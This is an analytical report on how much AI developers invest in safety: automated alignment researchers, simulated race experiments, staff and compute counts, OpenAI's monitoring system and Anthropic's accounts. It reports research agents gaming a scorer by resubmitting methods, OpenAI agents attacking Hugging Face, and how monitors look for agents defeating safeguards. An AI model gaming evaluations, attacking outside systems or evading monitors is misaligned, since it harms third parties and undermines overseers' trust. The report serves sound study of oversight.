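A developer might put off safety research because it expects AI models to do the work better and more cheaply in a year or two. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well current models can do part of this research. They built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

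Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They first surveyed the research literature, proposed a training method and waited for a monitor to approve the code. They then trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

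According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test hidden from the agents. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each fault. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

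The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they note that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to aligning a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been improving the model against the same kind of automated audit that produced this score, and the researchers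 did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Fixing faults that a reliable test can already measure is the one type of work that these results favour postponing. A fix that takes a company months today may take an agent a day or less next year.

However, the agents relied on earlier human research. People had built the tests, and 98 percent of the agents' methods for sycophancy were versions of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they ran each version only once. Early work on tests and methods therefore becomes more useful as automated researchers improve. So does work on supervising them. The monitors found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these cases an agent had resubmitted the same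 method to try for a higher score by chance.

Many alignment problems have no reliable test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on these problems could look convincing while containing errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. A developer would then train a successor that it wrongly believed was safe. Chen and colleagues are concerned that alignment research could also speed up less than capability research, because some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment much longer. A developer that plans to rely on automated researchers needs to be able to check their work first, which is a reason to research ways to check it early.

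### How competition changes the division

Competition can lead a company to choose a fix for its next release over research that would make later models safer. In the example with three models, suppose the company thinks it has a 50 percent chance of still competing when the second model is due and a 25 percent chance when the third is. If it counts only harm from its own models, the year of research prevents about 13 units of harm instead of 39. The fix still prevents only 5 units, but if the company needs it to release the first model on time, and a timely release is worth another 10 units to the company, it will choose the fix. The public would face the danger from later models whichever company supplied them, so the research is still worth about 39 units to the public.

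Some moves towards short-term work are reasonable. An 18-month research project can't help with a successor due in six months, and a quicker project may be better for the public too. Frequent releases also make an expiring fix less valuable. If the first model stayed in use for three months instead of a year, and its harm were spread evenly over the year, the fix would prevent only 1.25 units of harm. The company might still pay for the fix to be able to release the model.

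Companies could get more from durable research by sharing it. Suppose four companies of equal size each devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research. If they shared their findings and never duplicated work, each could use as much safety research as if it devoted 20 percent alone. By Gan's formula, a year of work would then leave 0.21 of the later hazard instead of 0.36. But each company would have a commercial reason to free-ride on the others' research.

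Some companies do share durable safety work. Anthropic released the software behind its automated researchers so that other developers could use it on their own models.

Fixes that take less work could free safety staff for research with longer-lasting benefits. But competing companies may use the time saved to release models sooner, as the laboratories in Gan's racing model do when safety research becomes more productive.

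## Experiments with people in simulated races

The models above assume that people will give up some safety if it helps them beat a rival. Researchers can test this assumption with paid volunteers by changing one feature of a contest, such as the number of rivals, and keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with real AI companies. The volunteers play for small sums and most are students or online workers, so the results are evidence about how people respond to competition rather than forecasts of what a company will do.

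### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) randomly paired online volunteers and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

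Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the other player did. But it raised the risk of a setback, which would wipe out all of the player's earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied faced this risk. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

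The rules imply these expected earnings for each player in a race of nine rounds:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points |

At the two higher risk levels, the players do much better if both stay Safe. But if one chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize instead of half. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 points. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so Unsafe play at that level is not a failure to cooperate.

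### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at the higher maximum risk and 55.8 percent at the lower one. The difference is about 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.84), so chance could easily explain it. With 241 players in the comparison, the test could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

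The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk to influence how often they chose Unsafe, especially when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe (p = 0.15), and it did not matter significantly more when the maximum risk was higher (p = 0.17).

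The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing how people played. These players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than players at either of the other levels (p = 0.049 for each, corrected for three comparisons). This suggests that people respond to danger when the contrast is big enough, but the researchers ran the three risk levels on different dates and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between risk levels were not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference and allowed for the pairing of players.

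### How players responded to each other

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the preregistered tests had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 players to see what predicted an Unsafe move. The fullest of their six main regressions gives these results:

| Predictor of an Unsafe move | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The other player chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
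| Each step ahead, if both players had just chosen Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8. If a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the other player's Safe move, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe move. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were about level in the race.

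The link with the other player's last move is the most consistent of these findings, but it is weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. Players were matched at random, so a link between two partners' choices probably arose during the race. But each choice could depend on everything that had happened so far, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as the causal effect of one move on the next.

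The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, but this effect is not significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17 for each step ahead, so players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe again. In the regression that doesn't separate these cases, race position has no significant effect.

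Players' first-round choices predicted their later ones in a simpler regression (coefficient 0.291, p below 0.05), but the evidence weakened when the researchers included later moves and positions. An early Unsafe move could reflect a lasting habit or an attempt to signal toughness.

The researchers then built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the other player's last move. The model produces more Unsafe play in the 10 percent group than in the other two, as the experiment did. The researchers chose the strategies after studying the data and adjusted the amount of random behaviour to fit it, so this match is not an independent test of the model.

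### What this race leaves out

A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game lacked the kind of externality that Gan's model of three laboratories depends on. The experiment also contained no shared safety work, because players could not pay for anything that would lower both sides' risk. A player who chose Safe gave up speed to protect their own prize.

Every pair also competed under the same rules. Without a group that developed the technology alone, or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some players may have chosen Unsafe for the extra points in each round. And each player decided alone, with a bonus of at most £5 at stake, whereas a company's decision may pass through managers, lawyers and a board.

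### More rivals and more news about winners

Other experiments vary the competition itself. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a tournament in which taking risks was always a mistake. They gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of those points on a lottery. In most groups, the lottery had a one-in-five chance of returning four times the bet. The student with the most points in each tournament won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

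The best bet is zero. With three rivals, a student who bets less than all of them wins whenever they all lose the lottery, which happens 51 percent of the time. A student who relies on winning the lottery succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The best strategy stays the same with any number of rivals up to three, yet the students' bets rose with competition:

| Students | Rivals | Told the winner's total after each round? | Average bet | Bets of zero |
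|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | No | 17.8 | 63% |
| 40 | 3 | No | 36.7 | 28% |
| 56 | 3 | Yes | 50.5 | 20% |

Going from one rival to three doubled the average bet (p < 0.001), and telling students the winner's total raised it by another 14 points (p = 0.011). For the remaining 56 students, the lottery paid ten times the bet instead of four, but they bet about the same as the others who heard the winner's total. This suggests that most of them were trying to win the tournament rather than just collect points.

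In most race models, extra competitors are dangerous because they make risk-taking more profitable. In this experiment risk-taking was never profitable, so it seems that competition can increase it beyond what the payoffs justify. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that people follow a rule of thumb that winners must take risks. Information about the winner may have strengthened this belief. A student who hears that somebody won with 250 points learns about one lucky bet but not about the bets that failed. News about successful AI companies could mislead their rivals in the same way.

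Company leaders have more time and better advice than these students, and practice helped some of the students. In the group that faced three rivals and heard the winner's total, the share of zero bets rose from 12 percent in the first five rounds to 29 percent in the last five. But the average bet hardly changed. The students in that group who never bet zero raised their average from 67 to 81 points (p = 0.053).

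### Professionals who fall behind

Finance professionals are more like the people who run technology companies than students are, because they make risky decisions for a living and often know how they rank. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran investment experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk when they saw a ranking or when their pay depended on a tournament. Students responded only to the tournament pay.

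This is better evidence than the two-player race that falling behind has an effect. It also suggests that a company could stop paying bonuses for capability and still have staff who take risks to climb a leaderboard. Announcing the results publicly may add little to that pressure. Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues tested this with 864 students and 330 professionals in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (2019). Naming winners or losers had only a minor effect on the professionals, because those who were behind were already taking more risk for their own satisfaction.

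How often people see their results may also affect how much risk they take. Investors usually take less risk when they check their investments often, because they see more losses. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), this effect disappeared when people competed for a prize, and those evaluated more often tended to take more risk. AI leaderboards that change every few weeks might similarly encourage developers to take risks, but the comparison is limited because a bad investment in these experiments harms nobody outside them.

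The leader in a race sometimes takes risks to protect its lead. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied contests in which two people each chose a safe or a risky strategy. In their theory, the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. Participants mostly played as the theory predicted. If both risky strategies always have the same result, the leader can stay ahead by taking the risk whenever the rival does. AI companies that build their systems in similar ways could be in this position. The leader might then copy a rival's shortcut, even though it could take more care and stay ahead if the rival also took more care.

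### Paying for a public good while competing

Investment contests contain no shared safety work either. The closest laboratory equivalent is a public-goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) compared an ordinary public-goods game with one that paid players by rank.

In the ordinary game, five players played ten rounds, and each unit a player contributed returned half a unit to each of the five. The contributor lost a net half unit while the others each gained half, so the contributor fell one unit behind every rival. In the ranked version, players received fixed amounts according to their place in the group, so falling behind by itself reduced what a player received.

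Contributing would lower a player's rank even if the project paid for itself. Suppose each unit contributed returned 1.2 units to every player, including the contributor. The contributor would gain a net 0.2 units and each rival would gain 1.2, so the contributor would lose one unit relative to each rival. A firm that cared only about rank would therefore refuse to fund a safety project that made it richer. However, the total prize money in the ranked game is fixed, so the players as a group lose nothing when nobody contributes. AI companies would lose as a group, because a disaster could hurt all of them and a safer industry could earn more.

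Some people contribute without understanding that it costs them money. *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* attributes about half of all cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion, in line with Andreoni's findings. Ordinary public-goods experiments may therefore overstate how much informed competitors would give to a joint project out of goodwill.

Competition can also make people less cooperative afterwards, when giving no longer affects their rank. Buser and Dreber (2016), in *The Flipside of Comparative Payment Schemes*, recruited 1,700 people in the United States through an online labour market. Participants first spent two minutes moving sliders on a screen to a target position. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four payment schemes:

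- 334 people earned 4 cents for each slider they placed correctly.
- 351 competed against three others. The best of the four earned 16 cents a slider and the rest nothing, and nobody learned the result.
- 655 competed in the same way and learned whether they had won.
- 360 entered a lottery in which one person in four, chosen at random, earned 16 cents a slider.

Everyone then received 80 cents and decided how much to give to a new group of four. The researchers doubled the gifts and divided them equally. People who had competed or been in the lottery gave significantly less than those who had earned a fixed rate. Those who knew they had lost gave even less. Winner-takes-all pay did not significantly improve performance on the sliders.

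The lottery result suggests that pressure to perform was not the cause. In a follow-up experiment, Buser and Dreber had people unscramble sentences containing words about competition, and this reduced giving by as much as the competitive pay had. They suggest that unequal rewards remind people of competitive norms, which influence their next decision. If this also happens inside companies, a team that has just competed for promotions may be less willing to help build a tool for everyone. But the effect was brief and occurred among strangers playing for cents, and it may not last among colleagues who work together for years.

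The effect of a ranking should also depend on what it rewards. If a group ranked its members by their contributions and gave the top contributors a larger share of the benefit, competition would give members a reason to contribute. A public ranking of companies by the safety research they publish would work this way if customers or recruits cared about the ranking.

### What the results mean for the models

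The experiments support the idea that developers watch their rivals and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may slow down if it expects its rival to do so. Players' choices in the two-player race were linked, which fits that assumption better than a model in which each firm chooses once and never reacts. The experiments also support the prediction of most race models that adding rivals increases risk-taking.

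These experiments count against the assumption that players calculate their best move correctly. Most of the Norwegian students' bets were mistakes, and the mistakes increased with competition, so models that assume perfectly rational firms may underestimate the risk from racing. The race experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a greater private danger reliably makes competitors more careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the earnings from mutual Unsafe play by three-quarters but made no visible difference to behaviour. A danger far larger than the loss of a few pounds might still change how people play.

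These experiments leave several assumptions untested. None of the contests included a disaster that destroyed every player's earnings, so they can't be used to estimate how much competitors ignore harm to one another. Players also couldn't carry a reputation from one race into the next or build up safety knowledge that made later rounds less dangerous.

Buser and Dreber's experiment also doesn't test Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that people move effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. Participants did one task after the other, so time spent on the sliders took nothing away from the public good. A closer test of underinvestment would let racing players spend time or money on lowering everyone's risk, and compare their spending when the prize depends on rank and when it doesn't.

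## Counts and surveys of staff, computing power, money and papers

Measuring how much safety work AI companies do requires figures on their staff, chips and spending, which experiments with volunteers can't provide. Companies publish few of these figures. Most of the available numbers come from web searches, blog posts, interviews and financial filings, and they measure different things.

### Counting safety staff

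In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist writing in Mint reported an estimate of how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies had declined to say, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to find out. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, at most about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

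Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It counted people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from harming users' mental health. It also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting faults.

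The estimate could be too low, because an engineer may work on safety every day without mentioning it online, or too high, because a bug bounty participant may not be an employee. The columnist calls it a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own. xAI did not respond. Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 people to Anthropic, which said this "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic also said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If Glass.ai found only a third of the safety staff at the four companies, the true share would be about 10 percent.

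Better data would not remove the problem behind Anthropic's objection. If 1,000 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they do as much safety work as 100 specialists, but a count of full-time safety staff leaves them all out. A count of everyone who does some safety work would overstate the total, because it would treat each of those engineers as equal to a specialist.

An earlier estimate by one former OpenAI employee used a much narrower definition of safety staff. Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. Glass.ai also counted people who protect today's users and secure today's products, so comparing the two figures can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff has grown since.

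The number of people is also a poor measure of what they achieve. According to the column in Mint, a core team of roughly a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work for which its chief executive shared a Nobel Prize. The columnist cites this as an example of humanitarian work that gets a lot of attention but few staff, but it also shows that a small team can produce a very valuable result.

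Staff counts will become a less useful measure of safety work as AI models do more of it. Anthropic has already had AI agents work on alignment problems, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. A company could then expand its safety work without hiring anyone, and the growth would appear only in its use of computing power.

### How the definition changes the share

Counts of safety work depend heavily on whether they include security. news.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt*, a German-language article, relays a newspaper report that OpenAI took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. The German word "Sicherheit" means both safety and security, but English-speaking researchers often treat the two as separate fields.

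Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, including 800 engineers and 40 others who work on alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. The company now moves a quarter of its engineers to security. It also has 60 content moderators, who deal with harmful material from users, and 100 people who make its products more reliable.

| What counts as safety | Staff | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
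| Alignment and tests for dangerous abilities | 40 | 2% |
| The above and security | 240 | 12% |
| The above and content moderation | 300 | 15% |
| The above and product reliability | 400 | 20% |

A company could truthfully claim that 20 percent of its employees work on safety, while a critic using a narrower definition could correctly put the share at 2 percent. If only half of that 2 percent publish their findings in a form that other developers can use, 1 percent of employees do shared safety work.

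The wider definitions are defensible, because engineers who stop an AI agent from escaping a test environment protect the people and companies it might have attacked, as well as their own employer. But most of this work secures one company's systems and gives other developers nothing they can use on theirs. It therefore belongs in a count meant to show how carefully a company runs its own systems, but not in one meant to test for underinvestment in shared safety work.

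### Twenty percent of what?

Computing power is a better measure than staff for work such as monitoring, where a few engineers may run software that checks millions of actions. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). OpenAI was tightening its controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested its unreleased model Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

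OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce outputs. It is also a large part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the successful attempts.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm,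 OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Much of the company's other computing falls outside these rules, including the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

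The overhead must therefore be less than 20 percent of all OpenAI's computing power, but how much less depends on how much inference the company monitors. If a company has 100 units of computing power, monitoring 30 units of inference takes another 6 units, and monitoring 10 takes another 2.

Press accounts simplified the figure. Fortune (2026) described it as an average added burden of 20 percent on "aspects of training". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes it as an addition to the computing power used by whatever the system covers, which is closer to OpenAI's wording. Constantin also reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. OpenAI warns that the overhead varies substantially from one training or evaluation workload to another.

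Higher overhead does not always mean more safety. If OpenAI invented a detector that worked equally well with half the computing power, its spending would fall and everyone would be just as safe. If it ran twice as many dangerous experiments, its monitoring costs would double without the company being any more cautious.

Monitoring one company's training runs is mostly private safety work, although it also protects outsiders that an escaped agent might attack. The monitoring system's design could become shared safety work if OpenAI published enough for others to copy it. The company promised more details in a later post.

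### Computing power that moved to safety

According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring.

This figure describes a change, so it doesn't show how much computing power OpenAI now uses for safety. Safety work would now have 7 to 12 percent if it previously had 2 percent, and 15 to 20 percent if it previously had 10 percent.

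The two figures also can't be added together, because the computing power that moved to safety already includes some for monitoring. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would account for the entire shift if the monitored inference used between a quarter and a half of OpenAI's computing power. If OpenAI monitors less than that, part of the shift went to other safety work.

Safety's share of computing power can also rise because capability work stops. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work. Suppose safety work uses 5 of a company's 100 units of computing power. If the company pauses other work that uses 40 units and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the computing power in use rises from 5 to 8.3 percent without any additional safety work.

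In February 2026, Chen told The Irish Times that long-term, foundational research took up the majority of OpenAI's computing power and investment (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). He was rejecting a claim that original research had become difficult outside the company's central teams. But foundational research includes work on building stronger models, so safety research could make up much of that majority or almost none of it.

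| OpenAI's figure | What it measures | What is needed to find safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% for monitoring | Extra computing power for each unit of monitored inference | The amount of monitored inference |
| 5–10% moved to safety | A change in how OpenAI divides its computing resources | Safety's share before the change |
| A majority for research | Computing power and investment for long-term research of all kinds | The part of this research that concerns safety |

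None of these figures gives the share of computing power that goes to safety research, which Gan's model of safety knowledge requires. Suppose a company spent 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and then moved another 10 percent to safety. Gan's formula implies that the company would learn about 37 percent faster if the added computing power all went to research, but no faster if it all went to monitoring, though monitoring might make its current systems much safer.

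OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team is also unrelated to the 20 percent for monitoring. The pledge was for research on controlling future systems, and it was a share of a different total.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Money would be a convenient common measure, because a company pays for both researchers and chips. Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't set a budget for safety.

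According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating expenses were about $17 billion, of which computing and infrastructure made up about 53 percent. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for the same category for all of 2025, or 58 percent of the $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

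Neither newspaper reports a separate amount for safety. The "computing and infrastructure" category groups spending by what Anthropic bought, so it can include chips used to test a model for deception as well as chips used to train its successor. Gan's figure of at least 73 percent for uses other than serving paying customers also doesn't separate safety work from capability work.

The missing breakdown could involve large sums. One percent of the $8.95 billion is about $90 million for six months. If each of the 119 people Glass.ai counted at Anthropic cost the company $1 million a year, together they would cost about $60 million over the same period. Outsiders who know only the number of safety staff could therefore badly misjudge how much the company spends on safety.

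Expense figures leave out sales that a company loses because of safety work. For example, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and the delay may cost the company sales later.

Enforcing rules against misuse can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which brings the nine-month total to about $33 billion. Customers who broke the rules therefore paid Anthropic about $1.7 to $2.3 billion.

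Anthropic earns money from customers suspected of breaking its commercial terms while it investigates them, so finding them sooner would reduce that revenue. This shows that the income a company gives up by enforcing its rules could be much larger than the wages of its safety staff. The lost income is not an estimate of the harm misuse does to the public, because a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anyone.

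The cost of responding to an accident is just as hard to measure. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the same amount would have covered between two and seven hours of Anthropic's spending. The experts' estimate does not include the engineers' time or the delayed research. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no total.

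A company's audience may also affect what it says about these costs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. A company that has just had an accident has a reason to emphasize its safety costs to the public, since a large bill suggests it has taken the problem seriously. An independent auditor with access to internal records could apply one definition of these costs to every company.

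### Papers, ratings and surveys

Publication counts measure shared safety work more closely than staff numbers or spending do, because other developers can use a method once they can read about it. However, safety's share of a company's papers can rise even if the company does no more safety research than before.

Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, of which 20 are about safety. It then keeps most of its capability findings secret, publishing only 30 papers about them and the same 20 on safety. Safety's share doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The number of useful safety findings matters more to other developers than this share, and that number has not changed.

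A simple count of papers also gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery, and it misses free software and tests that a company releases without a paper. Researchers must decide how to classify papers that serve both safety and capability, such as one on making models follow instructions more reliably.

Outside organisations can compare companies on several measures at once, but they depend heavily on what the companies disclose. A Stanford University study from late 2025, cited in the Mint column, suggests that AI companies have become more secretive. If a company reveals nothing about its safety work, raters who rely on public evidence can't tell whether it is neglecting that work or keeping it secret.

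The companies' refusal to give staff numbers is weak evidence about how much they prioritize safety. The columnist thinks it suggests that safety may not be the priority they claim, but also points out that they typically refuse to explain how they develop their most powerful models and what data they use to train them, which are clearly priorities. The refusal is better evidence that customers and recruits can't easily reward a company for safety work they can't see.

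Surveys of AI researchers can collect opinions that company records don't contain. But the surveys Gan cites cover the size of the danger, not the benefit of more safety research. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10 percent might oppose more funding because they see no promising project, while one who thinks it is 1 percent might favour a cheap project that would halve it.

Even if most researchers wanted companies to give safety a higher priority, some might mean alignment research and others protection against hackers. A more useful survey would describe a specific project and its cost, then ask how much the project would reduce the danger and who would benefit.

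### Why a share can't prove underinvestment

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on running AI agents and another $20 million on monitoring them. Detectors cost $5 million and prevent 80 percent of the harm the agents would otherwise cause. Automated investigators cost the other $15 million and prevent a further 15 percent.

Without monitoring, the company itself could expect to lose $50 million a year. The detectors save it $40 million of that and the investigators $7.5 million. The whole system saves the company $47.5 million a year and costs $20 million. But the investigators cost $15 million, twice what they save the company, so it would make more money without them.

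If people outside the company could expect to lose another $100 million a year, the investigators would prevent $22.5 million of harm in total, which is more than they cost. Spending 20 percent on monitoring is more than would maximize the company's profits, but it would be worthwhile for society, and a third stage of monitoring might be too.

The same reasoning applies to the 3.4 percent of staff that Glass.ai found. Hiring more people might achieve little if the four companies have already completed the most useful safety projects, but even a share several times larger could be too small if they have left cheap and effective projects undone. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to estimate how much harm one more safety researcher or one more chip would prevent, both for the company and for everyone else.

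## Company decisions when safety work competed with release schedules

Unlike staff counts and spending figures, a company's decisions can show what it gave up for safety, especially when safety work would delay a model or two teams want the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced several such choices since 2023. Sometimes they did less than they had promised, and other times they stopped training or held back a model. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, former employees or unnamed sources, and each decision has more than one possible explanation.

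### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, so at least some of its safety work was shared.

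OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. The company said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

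The pledge was also vague. According to one of Fortune's sources, nobody told the team whether to expect equal amounts each year or most of the computing power in the fourth year. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team's share of the company's total computing power would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. For example, a company that promised a team 20 of its 100 units of computing power over four years could keep that promise by providing 5 units a year. If the company had 300 units by the second year, the team would get less than 2 percent of the total that year.

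This case fits the models of incentives inside a company, in which the company gives chips to work with measurable results over work with distant benefits. Leaders may instead have judged that the team's projects were worth less than the alternatives. Given the reported refusals, the team probably had a use for more chips, but the refusals don't show what its rejected projects would have achieved.

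### The "code red"

In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI's staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports of his memo, the company postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. The postponed projects were all commercial, so the memo is not direct evidence that OpenAI cut safety work.

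Current and former OpenAI employees said in a February 2026 Irish Times article that researchers working on anything other than large language models were often refused computing power or given too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen replied to such complaints by saying that long-term research took up most of the company's computing power.

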